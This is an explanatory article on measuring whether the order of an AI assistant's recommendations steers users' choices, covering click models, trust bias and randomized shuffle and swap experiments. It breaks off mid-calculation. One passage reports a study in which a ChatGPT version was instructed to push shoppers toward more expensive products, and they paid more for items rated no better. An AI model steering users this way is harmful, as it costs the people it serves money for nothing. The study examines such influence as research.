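# Measuring whether the order of an AI assistant's recommendations steers what users choose

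## What it means for an assistant's ordering to steer a choice

A position experiment measures how much the order of a list affects what people pick from it. Web search researchers needed such experiments because users click the first result far more often than the tenth, and researchers can't tell from clicks alone whether the first result was better or just listed first. AI assistants (conversational systems built on a large language model, which recommend options in text, cards or speech) raise the same problem on a large scale. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at 1.2 billion people.

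Suppose a user asks an assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon for under €150 a night. The assistant recommends hotels A, B and C, in that order, and she books A. Perhaps A suited her best and the assistant put it first for that reason, in which case she would have booked it even if it had been last. Or perhaps any of the three would have suited her and she took A because it came first, in which case she would have booked B if B had been first. Her booking doesn't show which explanation is right. Even if most of a million users booked the first hotel, the assistant might be good at matching people to hotels, people might be following the order, or both.

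In *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper* (2026), a study by the marketing firm Citation Labs, 48 people thought aloud while drawing up shortlists of televisions, laptops, washer-dryer sets and car insurance, mostly in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. In AI Mode, 74% picked the item at the top of the answer. (The firm calls this a share of participants, but its *Google AI Mode Changes Buyer Shortlisting* gives a base of 137, so it is probably a share of tasks.) The firm concludes that first place in AI Mode's list may be worth more than first place in ordinary search ever was. That conclusion assumes the order caused the choices, which the study did not test by shuffling the answers.

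The shoppers' remarks give evidence both for and against steering. One laptop shopper reasoned, "Given that the first paragraph says Lenovo or Apple... going with that." Another had already expected the recommended models to be among the best and took the answer as confirmation. *How consumers navigate high-stakes purchases in AI Mode* (Indig, 2026) reports that the 26% who passed over the top item did so mainly because they recognized a brand lower down, so some users' preferences are strong enough to outweigh the order. The study cannot show how many of the other 74% already had preferences that matched the order.

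### The choice under the other order

Cut the list to two hotels and ignore users who book neither. For each user there are two facts: what she would choose if she met A first (order AB), and what she would choose if she met B first (order BA). Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. She meets only one order, so nobody ever observes both. But the pair sorts all users into four kinds:

- those who choose A under either order
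- those who choose B under either order
- those who choose whichever hotel comes first
- those who choose whichever hotel comes second

The *position effect* is the change in an option's chance of being chosen that is caused by moving it from one position to another. For hotel A it is

P(A chosen under AB) − P(A chosen under BA).

Under AB, the users who book A are its firm supporters plus those who take whichever hotel is listed first. Under BA, they are the same firm supporters plus those who take whichever is listed second. Subtracting A's share of bookings under BA from its share under AB removes the firm supporters, so A's popularity doesn't affect the result. The difference is the position effect, a net figure equal to the share of users who take the first hotel minus the share who take the second. If 30% of users take the first hotel and 10% take the second, the position effect is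 20 percentage points, although the order decides the choice of 40% of users.

Ordinary usage records cannot show how many users choose an option because it is listed first. Suppose two populations of 1,000 users each have an assistant that picks an order separately for every user. In the first, everyone has a firm favourite, half of them A and half B, and the assistant lists that favourite first for 740 of them. In the second, 480 people take whatever comes first. The other 520 have firm favourites, again evenly split, but the assistant guesses no better than chance, so 260 of them find their favourite on top. In both populations 740 users choose the top option, but the order steers no one in the first and 480 people in the second.

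| Population | Take the first hotel, assistant's order | Take the first hotel, coin-flip order | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm favourites, good matching | 740 | about 500 | 0 |
| Many order-followers, poor matching | 740 | about 740 | 48 points |

The coin separates the two populations because it carries no information about the user, whereas an assistant's own order does. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* explains that ChatGPT selects products based on the query and on context such as its memory of the user. If an assistant orders hotels this way, the people who see A first are disproportionately those who would have booked A anyway, so comparing them with people who see B first compares two different sorts of customer. With a coin flip, every kind of user has a one-in-two chance of seeing AB, so the two groups contain the same mix of users, apart from chance differences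 that shrink as the groups grow. Bookings in each group therefore estimate what the whole population would do if everyone saw that group's order. Comparing the two groups gives the average effect of the order without identifying which kind of user any one person is.

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform for short-term jobs, where users were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. The experiment varied which recommendations appeared but not how they were ranked, so the paper treats this drop as descriptive evidence rather than a causal effect of position. The 74% figure from AI Mode should also be treated as descriptive.

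### From moving a hotel to steering a user

A position effect describes how users' choices change when a hotel moves to a different place in the list. An assistant's effect on its users also depends on where it usually places each option. Its *ordering policy* is the rule, public or hidden, by which it orders options. The *steering effect* is the change in users' choices that this policy causes compared with a *reference order*, such as a random one.

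Suppose the second population uses an assistant that always lists A first. A gets 740 bookings: 480 from people who follow the order and 260 from its firm supporters. Under a random reference order, A would get about 500, so the steering effect is 24 points in A's favour, half the position effect. If the assistant itself ordered at random, the steering effect would be zero, though the position effect would still be 48 points. The steering effect of always listing A first would also be zero if the reference order were "cheapest first" and A were the cheapest. Because the steering effect depends on the reference order, the two need to be reported together.

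Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, draw a related distinction for predictive models whose predictions change the behaviour they are meant to predict. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its replacement. Write D(φ) and D(θ) for the patterns of behaviour that arise under each, and Risk(θ, D) for the average error of θ on behaviour D. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

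The equation holds because terms cancel, and it separates two ways a model can score well. The first term is small when the model fits how people already behave, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The bracket is negative when deploying the model shifts behaviour towards its predictions, which they call steering. An assistant that predicts a user will book A and lists A first scores well if the user books A, whether they would have done so anyway or did so because of the ordering. Accurate predictions of users' choices are therefore no evidence that the assistant doesn't influence those choices.

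They use "steering" more narrowly, to mean a platform pushing consumption towards its own objectives. Here, a steering effect is any change the order causes, whoever gains by it. Their related notion of performative power concerns how far a platform could move its users if it tried.

### The chain from request to choice

Order is only one of the things that can affect which hotel a user books. The assistant first decides which hotels to mention (their presence), then how to order and describe them. The user reads some or all of the answer and chooses a hotel.

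Each step can move the choice on its own. Citation Labs found that shoppers often never evaluated brands missing from AI Mode's answer, so presence can decide the choice before order has any effect. Wording also mattered, as when one insurance shopper leaned towards Travelers and USAA because the answer gave their savings in dollars and those of State Farm and GEICO in percentages. The analysts judged that about 70% of AI Mode participants skimmed. Search researchers use *examination* to mean that a user looks at an option, and *attractiveness* to mean the chance that she picks it once she has looked.

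A position experiment tests whether the order of recommendations affects what users choose. For example, it might change the order of the hotels in an assistant's answer, keep the description of each hotel the same, and count the bookings. Order may affect bookings because users stop reading before they reach the second hotel, or because they read everything and trust the first place as the assistant's advice. Booking counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

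Random assignment alone does not make a study a test of order. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, let them keep the change, and randomly assigned them to use ordinary search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer shoppers towards more expensive products. People with an assistant spent more than people with ordinary search, and those with the instructed version spent the most, over a euro extra on average. Because people were assigned at random, the tools caused the difference in spending. But the tools differed in many ways at once, and Zac and Gal attribute the difference mainly to which products the assistants showed and how they described them. The experiment is therefore evidence about presence and wording, and does not show what would have happened if the same products had appeared with the same descriptions in a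 different order.

### How assistants present recommendations in late 2026

The meaning of "first" depends on the format. In running prose, it is the hotel the user reads about first, and in a numbered list, it is number one. AI Mode combines text, tables and scrollable rows of products in a single answer, and Indig says its recommendation section typically holds two to five items. In speech, position is the order in which the user hears the options, and the user cannot look back at earlier ones.

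ChatGPT shows products in a carousel, a scrollable row of cards with pictures, prices and sometimes labels such as "Budget-friendly". OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced side-by-side comparisons, where a product's position can vary across the screen as well as down it. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) announced an older feature that asks clarifying questions and then builds a buyer's guide.

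OpenAI's shopping help page lists factors ChatGPT considers when it selects products, including price, reviews and the user's stated needs, but gives no rule for the order of products in the carousel. According to the page, ChatGPT ranks the shops that sell a given product by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the shop is the maker or main seller. The price on the first screen typically comes from the first shop on that list and may not be the lowest. Changing the order of shops can therefore also change the price a user sees on the card, so an experimenter who shuffled shops would have to hold that price fixed to measure the effect of order alone.

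Ads now appear near these recommendations. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by August 11 had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Users on the Free and Go plans see the ads in labelled units below the answer, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Modern Retail's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported in August that one unit can hold several products. The ads therefore also have an order. In February OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first, but its help page now also lists advertisers' bids as a factor. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a further test in September that lets users who click an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser.

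Google already shows shopping ads in AI Mode below the unpaid results, with a "Sponsored" label, and is testing similar formats for travel. In May 2026, Google announced a test of "Highlighted Answers" in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). These are labelled ads that can appear within AI Mode's own list of recommendations. Such an ad adds a label and changes which options the user sees as well as their order, so comparing answers with and without it would not isolate the effect of position. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, described an apparent test in October with product results under the headings "Sponsored" and "All products", but could not tell from the screenshots whether the second group contained ads. The same month, Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reported that Google was extending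 AI Mode ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions.

Some assistants don't carry ads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* noted in February that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was marketing its refusal to run ads. Google's separate Gemini app was also holding off on ads at the time, though Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, points to a Google DeepMind job listing as a sign that ads are planned for the app.

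### Steering without intent or harm

OpenAI states that its product results are not ads and that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Both statements are about what determines the answer, and both can be true while the order still steers users, since some hotel has to come first and some users will choose it because it is first. An alphabetical list steers more people towards the Hotel Avenida than a random one would, even if nobody intended it. In Zac and Gal's experiment, shoppers using ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini also spent more than those using ordinary search, though only the customized version had instructions to push more expensive products.

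Whether an assistant steers a choice is a separate question from whether the steering harms the user. If a traveller always takes the first hotel listed, the assistant steers her just as much by putting a quiet, cheap hotel at the top as by putting a bad one there, but she benefits from the first ordering. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to record something besides the choice, such as what the user paid or how satisfied she was afterwards. Zac and Gal had the prices and used Amazon's user ratings as a rough guide to quality. They found that the shoppers with assistants paid more for clothes that other customers rated no higher.

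## Click models: separating what users saw from what they wanted

A *click model* is a probability model that explains clicks by whether users looked at a result and, if so, whether they liked it. Search researchers developed the classic ones between about 2007 and 2009, when a results page was mostly a column of ten links. They wanted to explain a pattern already found in eye-tracking studies.

For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked Cornell students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often. They mostly read from the top down and paid much less attention to results below about the sixth, which they usually had to scroll to reach.

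Google tends to put the better result first, so the students may have clicked the first result because it was better or because they trusted Google's ranking. The researchers gave a second group of students either Google's own order, the same page with the top two results swapped, or the whole page reversed. Judges separately rated how promising each result looked. In Google's order, when the judges preferred the first result, students clicked only the first on 19 pages and only the second on one. If order made no difference, the second result should have had a similar lead when the judges preferred it, but students clicked only the first on five of those pages and only the second on two. With the top two swapped, when the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked only the first on ten pages and only the second on seven. Joachims and colleagues call this preference for the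 first result *trust bias*.

The evidence for it is thin, because only 16 students had usable recordings in this part of the study and the significance test treats their clicks as independent. Some students may instead have clicked the first result because it looked good enough. In the earlier recordings, the eye tracker had registered no look at the second result before about 43% of clicks on the first, so those students hadn't compared the two.

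### The position-based model

The position-based model splits a click into two events. The user examines a result, with a chance that depends only on its position, and then clicks it, with a chance that depends only on the result:

P(click) = e(k) × a

Here e(k) is the chance that a user examines position k, and a is the result's attractiveness. Suppose all users examine the first position and half examine the second. A result with an attractiveness of 30% then gets 30 clicks per 100 views in first place and 15 in second.

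The model implies that every result loses the same fraction of its clicks when it moves from first place to second, whatever else is on the page. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, found a large exception. When British users searched for "myspace", 97% clicked www.myspace.com if it came first, but only 11% did if it came second, below uk.myspace.com. Results typically lose about half their clicks when they drop from first to second, so a model that considered only position used the 11% to predict that 21% would click www.myspace.com in first place. The prediction was wrong because most people who saw the British site at the top had no reason to look further, so the number of users who examined the second position depended on what was in the first.

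### The cascade model

Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and tested four explanations of how clicks responded. The best explanation for the top positions was the cascade model, in which users read downwards and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result. A user clicks the second result only if she has passed over the first:

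P(click on second result) = (1 − a₁) × a₂

For the third result, the formula multiplies a₃ by both (1 − a₁) and (1 − a₂), and so on down the page.

In this model, how many clicks a result loses by being second depends on how attractive the first result is. A result with 30% attractiveness gets 3 clicks per 100 views when listed below one with 90% attractiveness, but 27 when listed below one with 10%. If people choose hotels this way, an experiment that pairs a hotel with weak rivals will find a smaller position effect than one that pairs it with strong rivals.

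The cascade model assumes that users click once and never come back, so it can't describe someone who opens several results, or who reads the whole list and then returns to the first. To test it on real searches, Chapelle and Zhang had to discard every session with no clicks or more than one. Their own model also assumes that users read down the page, but it separates clicking a result from being satisfied with it. A user who isn't yet satisfied goes on to the next result with a fixed probability, and 90% fitted their data best. The model predicted a click rate of 95% for www.myspace.com in first place, close to the actual 97%. But it doesn't allow for users who go back up the page, and the researchers dropped the roughly 3% of sessions where clicks came out of order. Data from search pages also can't show whether people read an AI assistant's answer from the top down and stop.

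### Trust in the ranking

In the position-based and cascade models, position affects only whether a user looks at a result. Once she has looked, a result is as attractive in tenth place as in first. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, dropped that assumption. They distinguish a result's true relevance from what the user judges it to be, and let that judgement vary with position:

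P(click) = e(k) × [h(k) × r + f(k) × (1 − r)]

Here r is the chance that the result is relevant. A user who examines the result at position k clicks it with probability h(k) if it is relevant and f(k) if it is not. If h is always 1 and f is always 0, users judge relevance perfectly and the formula reduces to the position-based model. Because users trust the ranking, they are more likely to click an irrelevant result they examine near the top, so f is larger there.

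Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model to clicks from Google's search tools for Gmail and Google Drive, and it matched the clicks better than the position-based model did. They estimated that most errors were clicks on irrelevant results near the top. Users seemed to recognize relevant results accurately even in low positions.

That last finding is less secure than the first, because clicks alone can't separate examination from judgement. Suppose half of users examine a position, and they click every relevant result and 20% of irrelevant ones. Now suppose everyone examines it, and they click half of relevant results and 10% of irrelevant ones. Both cases produce the same number of clicks whatever the value of r, since only the products e × h and e × f affect the total. Shuffling results is enough to estimate the position-based model, but Agarwal and colleagues note that it can't estimate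 all the parameters in theirs.

Trust also undermines a standard correction called inverse propensity scoring. If half of users examine a position, the correction counts each click there twice to make up for the users who never looked. But it treats a click that came from trust as a sign of relevance. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes an affine correction, which subtracts the clicks expected from trust before scaling up the rest.

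An assistant's order can steer users' choices through both examination and trust, so separating the two matters less for measuring the total effect than for deciding what to do about it. Fitting all three hotels on one screen might help users who stop reading early, but it would do little for those who read everything and still treat first place as a recommendation.

### One set of clicks, several explanations

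Suppose a result that always comes first gets 30 clicks per 100 views, and another that always comes second gets 15. Assume that everyone examines the first. Each of these explanations fits the clicks exactly:

| Explanation | Users who examine second place | Attractiveness of the second result | Its clicks per 100 views if it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally attractive results, half the examination | 50% | 30% | 30 |
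| Equal examination, half the attractiveness | 100% | 15% | 15 |
| Cascade: users stop at the first result they like | 70% | about 21% | about 21 |
| Equally good results, but trust doubles clicks on the first | 100% | 15% in second place, 30% in first | 30 |

Depending on the explanation, the position effect of moving the second result to the top could be 15 percentage points, about 6 points or zero. More extreme explanations also fit. For example, if only 15% of users examine second place and all of them click, the result would get 100 clicks per 100 views at the top.

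More views from the same ranker would make the 15% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which row of the table is right, because every row predicts 15%. Adding more searches doesn't help either, even if the position-based model is correct. One search gives two click rates, but there are three unknowns: the attractiveness of each result and the share of users who examine second place. A thousand searches, each with its own two results in a fixed order, give 2,000 click rates and 2,001 unknowns, because each new result adds one click rate and one unknown, its attractiveness. If just one of those second-place results sometimes came first, the logs would contain one more click rate but no more unknowns, and the model would have a single solution.

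Chapelle and Zhang made this point in 2009, when they called the fit "ill-defined" unless results appear in different positions. They could fit their models because search engines constantly change their rankings, which moves some results up and down. They also showed that using the average click rate at each position to measure examination makes attention seem to fall off too fast down the page. Better results tend to come first, so the average mixes the advantage of the position with the quality of the results usually shown there. The average would be a valid measure if the search engine ordered results at random.

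Another way to use such logs is to count only clicks that go against the order. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, she probably saw both and preferred the third. Joachims and colleagues found that preferences inferred this way matched their judges' about 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another about 90% of the time. But this method can't infer preferences from users who take the first result, so in AI Mode it would cover only the 26% who passed over the top item and leave out the 74% whose behaviour is in question.

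Inferring preferences from clicks that agree with the displayed order is riskier. Joachims and colleagues also tested the rule that a user prefers the result she clicked to the unclicked one just below it. They calculated that if someone blindly clicked the first link every time, this rule would match the judges' preferences 62.4% of the time, because Google had already put many of the better results on top.

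### Two-tower models and overlapping results

The click models of the 2000s are mostly no longer used in products, but two-tower models, which YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex have all used, are built on the same main idea. A two-tower model has one neural network that scores a result from its content and another that scores the circumstances in which the user saw it, such as its position and the type of device. The model adds the two scores to get the log-odds of a click, which is the logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. After training, engineers rank new results by the content score alone.

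Adding scores instead of multiplying probabilities does not remove the ambiguity. The gap between 30 and 15 clicks per 100 views is about 0.9 in log-odds. The model makes the same predictions whether it subtracts 0.9 from the second position's score, subtracts it from the second result's score, or splits it between the two.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) works out when logs make a click model *identifiable*, meaning that only one set of values fits the data it would produce. Each position is represented by a dot, and two dots are connected if the same result for the same search has appeared in both positions. If all the dots form one connected network, the logs determine the scores, apart from a constant that researchers remove by setting the first position's score to zero. No result needs to appear in every position. If some results have appeared in both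 first and second place, and others in both second and third, researchers can also compare first with third. This part of the argument builds on 2024 work by Chen and colleagues on earlier click models.

Hager and colleagues add a second method, which works even if no result ever changes position. Suppose one hotel always comes first in searches for Lisbon, and a hotel with nearly the same price, rating and facilities always comes second in searches for Porto. If similar hotels are about equally attractive, comparing their clicks is almost like moving one hotel from first place to second. A model that scores results by their features can use such comparisons to estimate the effect of position. This is useful in email search, where the same query and document rarely recur, and could be useful for assistants, whose answers are often just as specific to one user.

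The model now relies on the assumption about similar hotels instead of on changes of position, and that assumption gets harder to satisfy as the model becomes more detailed. Many hotels look alike when the model uses only price and rating, but almost none do when it uses a hundred features. Deep neural networks can also give very different scores to nearly identical results. The number of combinations that the data must connect also grows quickly as more conditions are added. In an example from Hager and colleagues, five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations. An assistant that recommends hotels in text, cards and speech would face the same problem.

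They checked the theory by simulating a million search sessions with a known position effect, using results from Microsoft's Bing. A model with a separate score for every result failed to recover the effect when the ranker never changed its order, but succeeded at every level of shuffling they tried. Models that scored results by their features recovered the effect even without shuffling. But this was an idealized test, because those models had the same form as the rule that generated the clicks.

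### When the ranker knows more than the model

Models never match users' behaviour perfectly, and their errors matter most when they are correlated with the ranking. Suppose a user tells an assistant that she sleeps badly, and a week later the assistant lists a quiet hotel first. She books it. A researcher whose data includes prices and ratings but not the earlier conversation sees two similar hotels, one of which gets more bookings when it is listed first. The model then attributes bookings to the hotel's position that users made because the rooms were quiet.

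Hager and colleagues simulated this problem by letting the ranker use all 136 features of each result while the click model was given only 100. The estimates of position bias were wrong, and the error grew as the order became less random. The same happened when they fitted a straight-line model to users whose preferences followed a curve. A ranker that put the worst results first distorted the estimates just as much as one that put the best first. The error therefore comes from a consistent link between a result's position and whatever the click model fails to capture, regardless of whether the ranking is good.

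This helps explain why, in earlier research, two-tower models trained on clicks from better rankers produced worse rankings. Hager and colleagues show that a good ranker does not confound position with relevance if the model describes users correctly and the logs contain enough overlap, although some researchers had concluded that such confounding was inevitable. The earlier simulations sorted results directly by experts' ratings, so they neither moved results between positions nor gave the click model all the information the ranker used. Giving more weight to results in positions where they rarely appear reduced the distortion, but only if the ranker sometimes varied its order, because a fixed order shows each result in only one position.

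*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* reports a 10-point fall in favourites down the list of recommendations on Timee, a Japanese platform for short-term jobs. The researchers treat this fall as only descriptive because Timee normally shows each worker the 16 jobs she seems most likely to favourite, so the jobs near the top may have been more appealing to begin with. Their sample of more than 800,000 recommendation views makes the 10-point figure precise but doesn't help to explain it. They also randomly chose which of two prefectures would get a new recommendation system, but that allows a comparison of the two systems, not of positions within a list.

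Attempts to correct for position in real search logs have had mixed results. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) revisits a dataset of more than 1.2 billion sessions from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. In the original experiments on it, none of four correction methods beat a simple method that didn't account for position bias. The experiments tested how well the trained models ranked results, which only indirectly checks whether they estimated the effect of position correctly, so the finding doesn't mean that Baidu's users ignored position.

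A more direct check is to compare estimates from ordinary logs with estimates from randomized positions. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) did this for a site where customers search for professionals to hire. When the researchers swapped the positions of some results at random, they found a large position bias, but much smaller than they had earlier estimated from non-randomized data. The earlier estimates had led the company to give too much credit for contacts to professionals near the bottom and too little to those near the top.

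Logs can also hide a position effect. Suppose an assistant puts a hotel with an attractiveness of 15% first, perhaps for a higher commission, and one with an attractiveness of 30% second. If everyone examines the first hotel and half of users examine the second, each gets 15 clicks per 100 views. The second hotel would get twice as many clicks if it came first, but the equal click rates make it look as if order doesn't matter.

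## Randomizing positions: shuffles, swaps and differences between rankers

Choosing positions at random breaks the link between a result's quality and its place in the list. Search companies have done this in several ways, from shuffling many results at once to swapping only two neighbours. The milder methods harm users less, but they rely more on a click model to estimate what the experiment didn't test.

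### Shuffling the list

The most direct experiment is to show all the results in random order for a small share of searches and log the order and the clicks. Each result is equally likely to land in any position, so over many searches the first position holds the same mix of good and bad results as the tenth. The effect of position can therefore be calculated from click rates, without a click model. If users click 30% of the results in first place and 20% of those in second, moving a result from first to second lowers its click rate by 10 percentage points on average.

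*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* explains the decision not to fully shuffle search results at Thumbtack, a site where customers look for professionals to hire. The researchers expected a full shuffle to reduce successful matches and perhaps harm the site's reputation, since customers would see that the results were poor. The paper also suggests that visitors adapt to the ranking they expect, so position bias may change once they notice a bad one. If an assistant listed party hostels first for someone who wanted a quiet hotel, she might start reading every list to the end, and the experiment would then measure how people treat lists they have learned to distrust.

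*Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011) describes an experiment that shuffled only the top four results and logged which of the 24 possible orders each user saw. All four results lost clicks in a similar way as they moved down. But when the usual top result was above it, the result normally ranked second got far fewer clicks in second place than its average there across all the shuffles. The average effect of position in shuffled lists can therefore differ from the effect in the list that users normally see.

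Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, measured how such shuffles affected users of an email search service and a file search service. They scored each search 1 for a click on the first result, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, then averaged the scores. Shuffling the top three results lowered the average by 14% in email search, and shuffling the top five lowered it by 31% in file search.

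Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Learning to Rank using Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation*, suggest shuffling the results once per query and then keeping that order. Someone who repeats a search sees the same list, which makes the experiment less disruptive. But each result then has only one position for a given query, so positions have to be compared across many queries.

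### Swapping first place with another position

A swap experiment moves only two results. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016), the search engine swaps the first result with the one at some lower position k in a random share of searches. The log has to record which searches were eligible, whether the swap took place, and what the user clicked. The experimenter has to compare the swapped searches with the eligible searches that kept their original order by chance, not with all the other searches on the site.

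Suppose a coin decides whether hotel A comes first and B second, or the other way round. Write A₁ for A's click rate in first place and A₂ for its click rate in second, and likewise B₁ and B₂ for hotel B. Each hotel is in each position half the time, so the average click rates at the two positions are

c₁ = ½ (A₁ + B₁)

c₂ = ½ (A₂ + B₂)

Subtracting one from the other gives

c₁ − c₂ = ½ [(A₁ − A₂) + (B₁ − B₂)]

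Each round bracket is one hotel's position effect, so the difference between the two click rates is the average position effect for the pair. This step assumes only that a coin flip decided the order, so it holds whether users stop reading early, trust the first place, or behave in a way no click model describes. In the earlier population with many order-followers, the formula gives 74% − 26% = 48 points.

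Search researchers usually want the ratio of examination rates instead, and for that they need the position-based model, in which a click rate is examination times attractiveness. Put e(1) × a for each hotel's click rate in first place and e(2) × a for its click rate in second. Then

c₂ / c₁ = [e(2) × (a_A + a_B)] / [e(1) × (a_A + a_B)] = e(2) / e(1)

The sum of the two hotels' attractiveness appears in both the numerator and the denominator because the coin flip put each hotel in each position equally often. The sum cancels only if the model is right that users are equally likely to examine either hotel in a given position, and that being first makes neither hotel more attractive.

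The equal chances matter because if the engine made the swap in only 10% of searches, first place would usually hold the original top result, and the results shown in the two positions would differ in average attractiveness. Joachims and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the original first result's click rate when it stays on top with its click rate when it moves to position k. This works whatever share of searches the engine swaps. They ran the experiment for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles, exchanging the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. They estimated that users examined the least-seen of these positions about 12% as often as the first.

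### What a swap would show in the 30-versus-15 example

In the earlier example with 30 clicks per 100 views in first place and 15 in second, the explanations that fit the clicks make different predictions about what happens when the two results change places:

| Explanation | Clicks on the old second result, now first | Clicks on the old first result, now second | Average position effect | Ratio c₂ / c₁ |
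|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally attractive results, half the examination | 30 | 15 | 15 points | 0.50 |
| Equal examination, half the attractiveness | 15 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cascade: users stop at the first result they like | about 21 | about 24 | about 6 points | 0.75 |
| Equally good results, but trust doubles clicks on the first | 30 | 15 | 15 points | 0.50 |
| Only 15% examine second place, and all of them click | 100 | 4.5 | about 55 points | 0.15 |

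If the old second result gets 15 clicks at the top, the order had no effect and the first result was better. If it gets 30, the order accounted for the whole gap. A swap still can't separate the first explanation from the fourth, because the position effect is 15 points whether users look at the second result less or trust it less.

In the cascade row, where the position-based model is wrong, 70% of users examine second place when the original first result is on top, and about 79% do when the other result is there. The ratio of 0.75 matches neither figure, and it would change with a different pair of results. The difference between the positions still correctly measures the average position effect for this pair.

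In the earlier logs, a worse hotel listed first and a better one listed second got equal clicks, which hid the effect of position. Swapping the two would also reveal that effect, because the better hotel would then get 30 clicks per 100 views and the worse one 7.5.

### Swapping neighbours

Moving a poor result from twentieth place to first harms the user more than moving it up one place. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a design that swaps only the results at positions k − 1 and k. Swapping the first two results lowered their score by 7% in email search and 12% in file search, at most about half the drop caused by the shuffles. Swapping lower pairs made no statistically significant difference. Thumbtack also chose this design, swapping one random pair of neighbouring results in each search in the experiment. However, users click less often further down the page, so the experiment may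 have to run longer.

Neighbour swaps don't directly show what happens when a hotel moves from first place to third, because no hotel makes that move. The position-based model fills the gap by assuming that the ratio between two positions is the same for every hotel. The experimenter can then multiply the ratios:

e(3) / e(1) = [e(2) / e(1)] × [e(3) / e(2)]

If users examine second place half as often as first, and third place 80% as often as second, they examine third place 40% as often as first. Errors multiply too, so four ratios that are each 5% too high give a product about 22% too high.

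Hager and colleagues describe positions as a network, in which swaps with first place connect every other position to the first, while neighbour swaps form a chain. Either design is enough to estimate the position-based model, but only the comparisons that the experimenter made directly are free of the model's assumptions. Wang and colleagues could check those assumptions because they had run both neighbour swaps and shuffles of the top results. The ratios from the two designs closely matched, which is good evidence for the model in short lists where users click at most once, but weaker evidence for a page of hotels that people compare at length.

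FairPairs, an earlier method that also swaps neighbouring results, aims instead to find out which of two results users prefer. Radlinski and Joachims introduced it in 2006 in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*. The search engine flips a coin to decide whether to pair the results as 1–2, 3–4 and so on, or as 2–3, 4–5 and so on. It then flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two results, so no result moves more than one place. The engine logs the pairs, their order and the clicks. Each click on the lower result of a pair counts as a vote for it over the upper one. Radlinski and Joachims count only clicks on the lower result because people who click it have usually seen the upper one as well.

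FairPairs compares result B's click rate when it is below result A with A's click rate when it is below B. Both rates are measured in the lower position, so position affects them equally and the comparison shows which result users prefer. A position experiment would use the same log to compare A's click rate above B with its click rate below B, which changes the position but keeps the result the same.

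To identify the better result from its votes, FairPairs must assume that replacing a result with a more relevant one raises clicks at that position by more than it raises clicks on the result below. To check this, Radlinski and Joachims ran FairPairs for about three months on a search engine for the arXiv collection of scientific articles, with 44,399 queries. They also moved the fiftieth result to a random position in the top eight, expecting it to be worse than the results around it. Users clicked it less often than the usual results in the same position, so the votes correctly identified it as worse. But when it was first or second, users still clicked it on more than 5% of queries, while the engine's own fifth result got clicks on about 5%.

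The misplaced result also slightly reduced clicks on the result below it, perhaps because some users gave up when they saw it. The cascade model predicts the opposite, since people who reject one result should move on to the next. In the 2011 shuffle of four results, the usual first result drew clicks away from the one below it. A hotel's neighbours can therefore raise or lower clicks on it. An experiment that swaps A with B measures A's position effect only in lists where B takes the other place.

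### Using differences between past rankers

Search engines often change their ranking software, and each change moves some results without any deliberate swap. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, use these moves in a method they call intervention harvesting. For each logged query, they work out where every past ranker would have put each result. If one ranker would have put a hotel first and another would have put it second, the hotel enters the comparison between those positions. The same query never has to occur twice, because the other ranker's placement can be worked out without showing it to a user.

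The method needs weights because the rankers have usually served different numbers of queries. Suppose an old ranker served 9,000 searches with hotel A first and B second, and a new one served 1,000 with the order reversed. Users examine both positions equally, and 30% click A and 15% click B in either position. The raw click rate is still 28.5% in first place and 16.5% in second, because the more popular hotel was usually first.

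The weight for a hotel in a given position is the number of searches served by rankers that put it there. Dividing clicks by these weights gives

first place: 2,700 / 9,000 + 150 / 1,000 = 0.45

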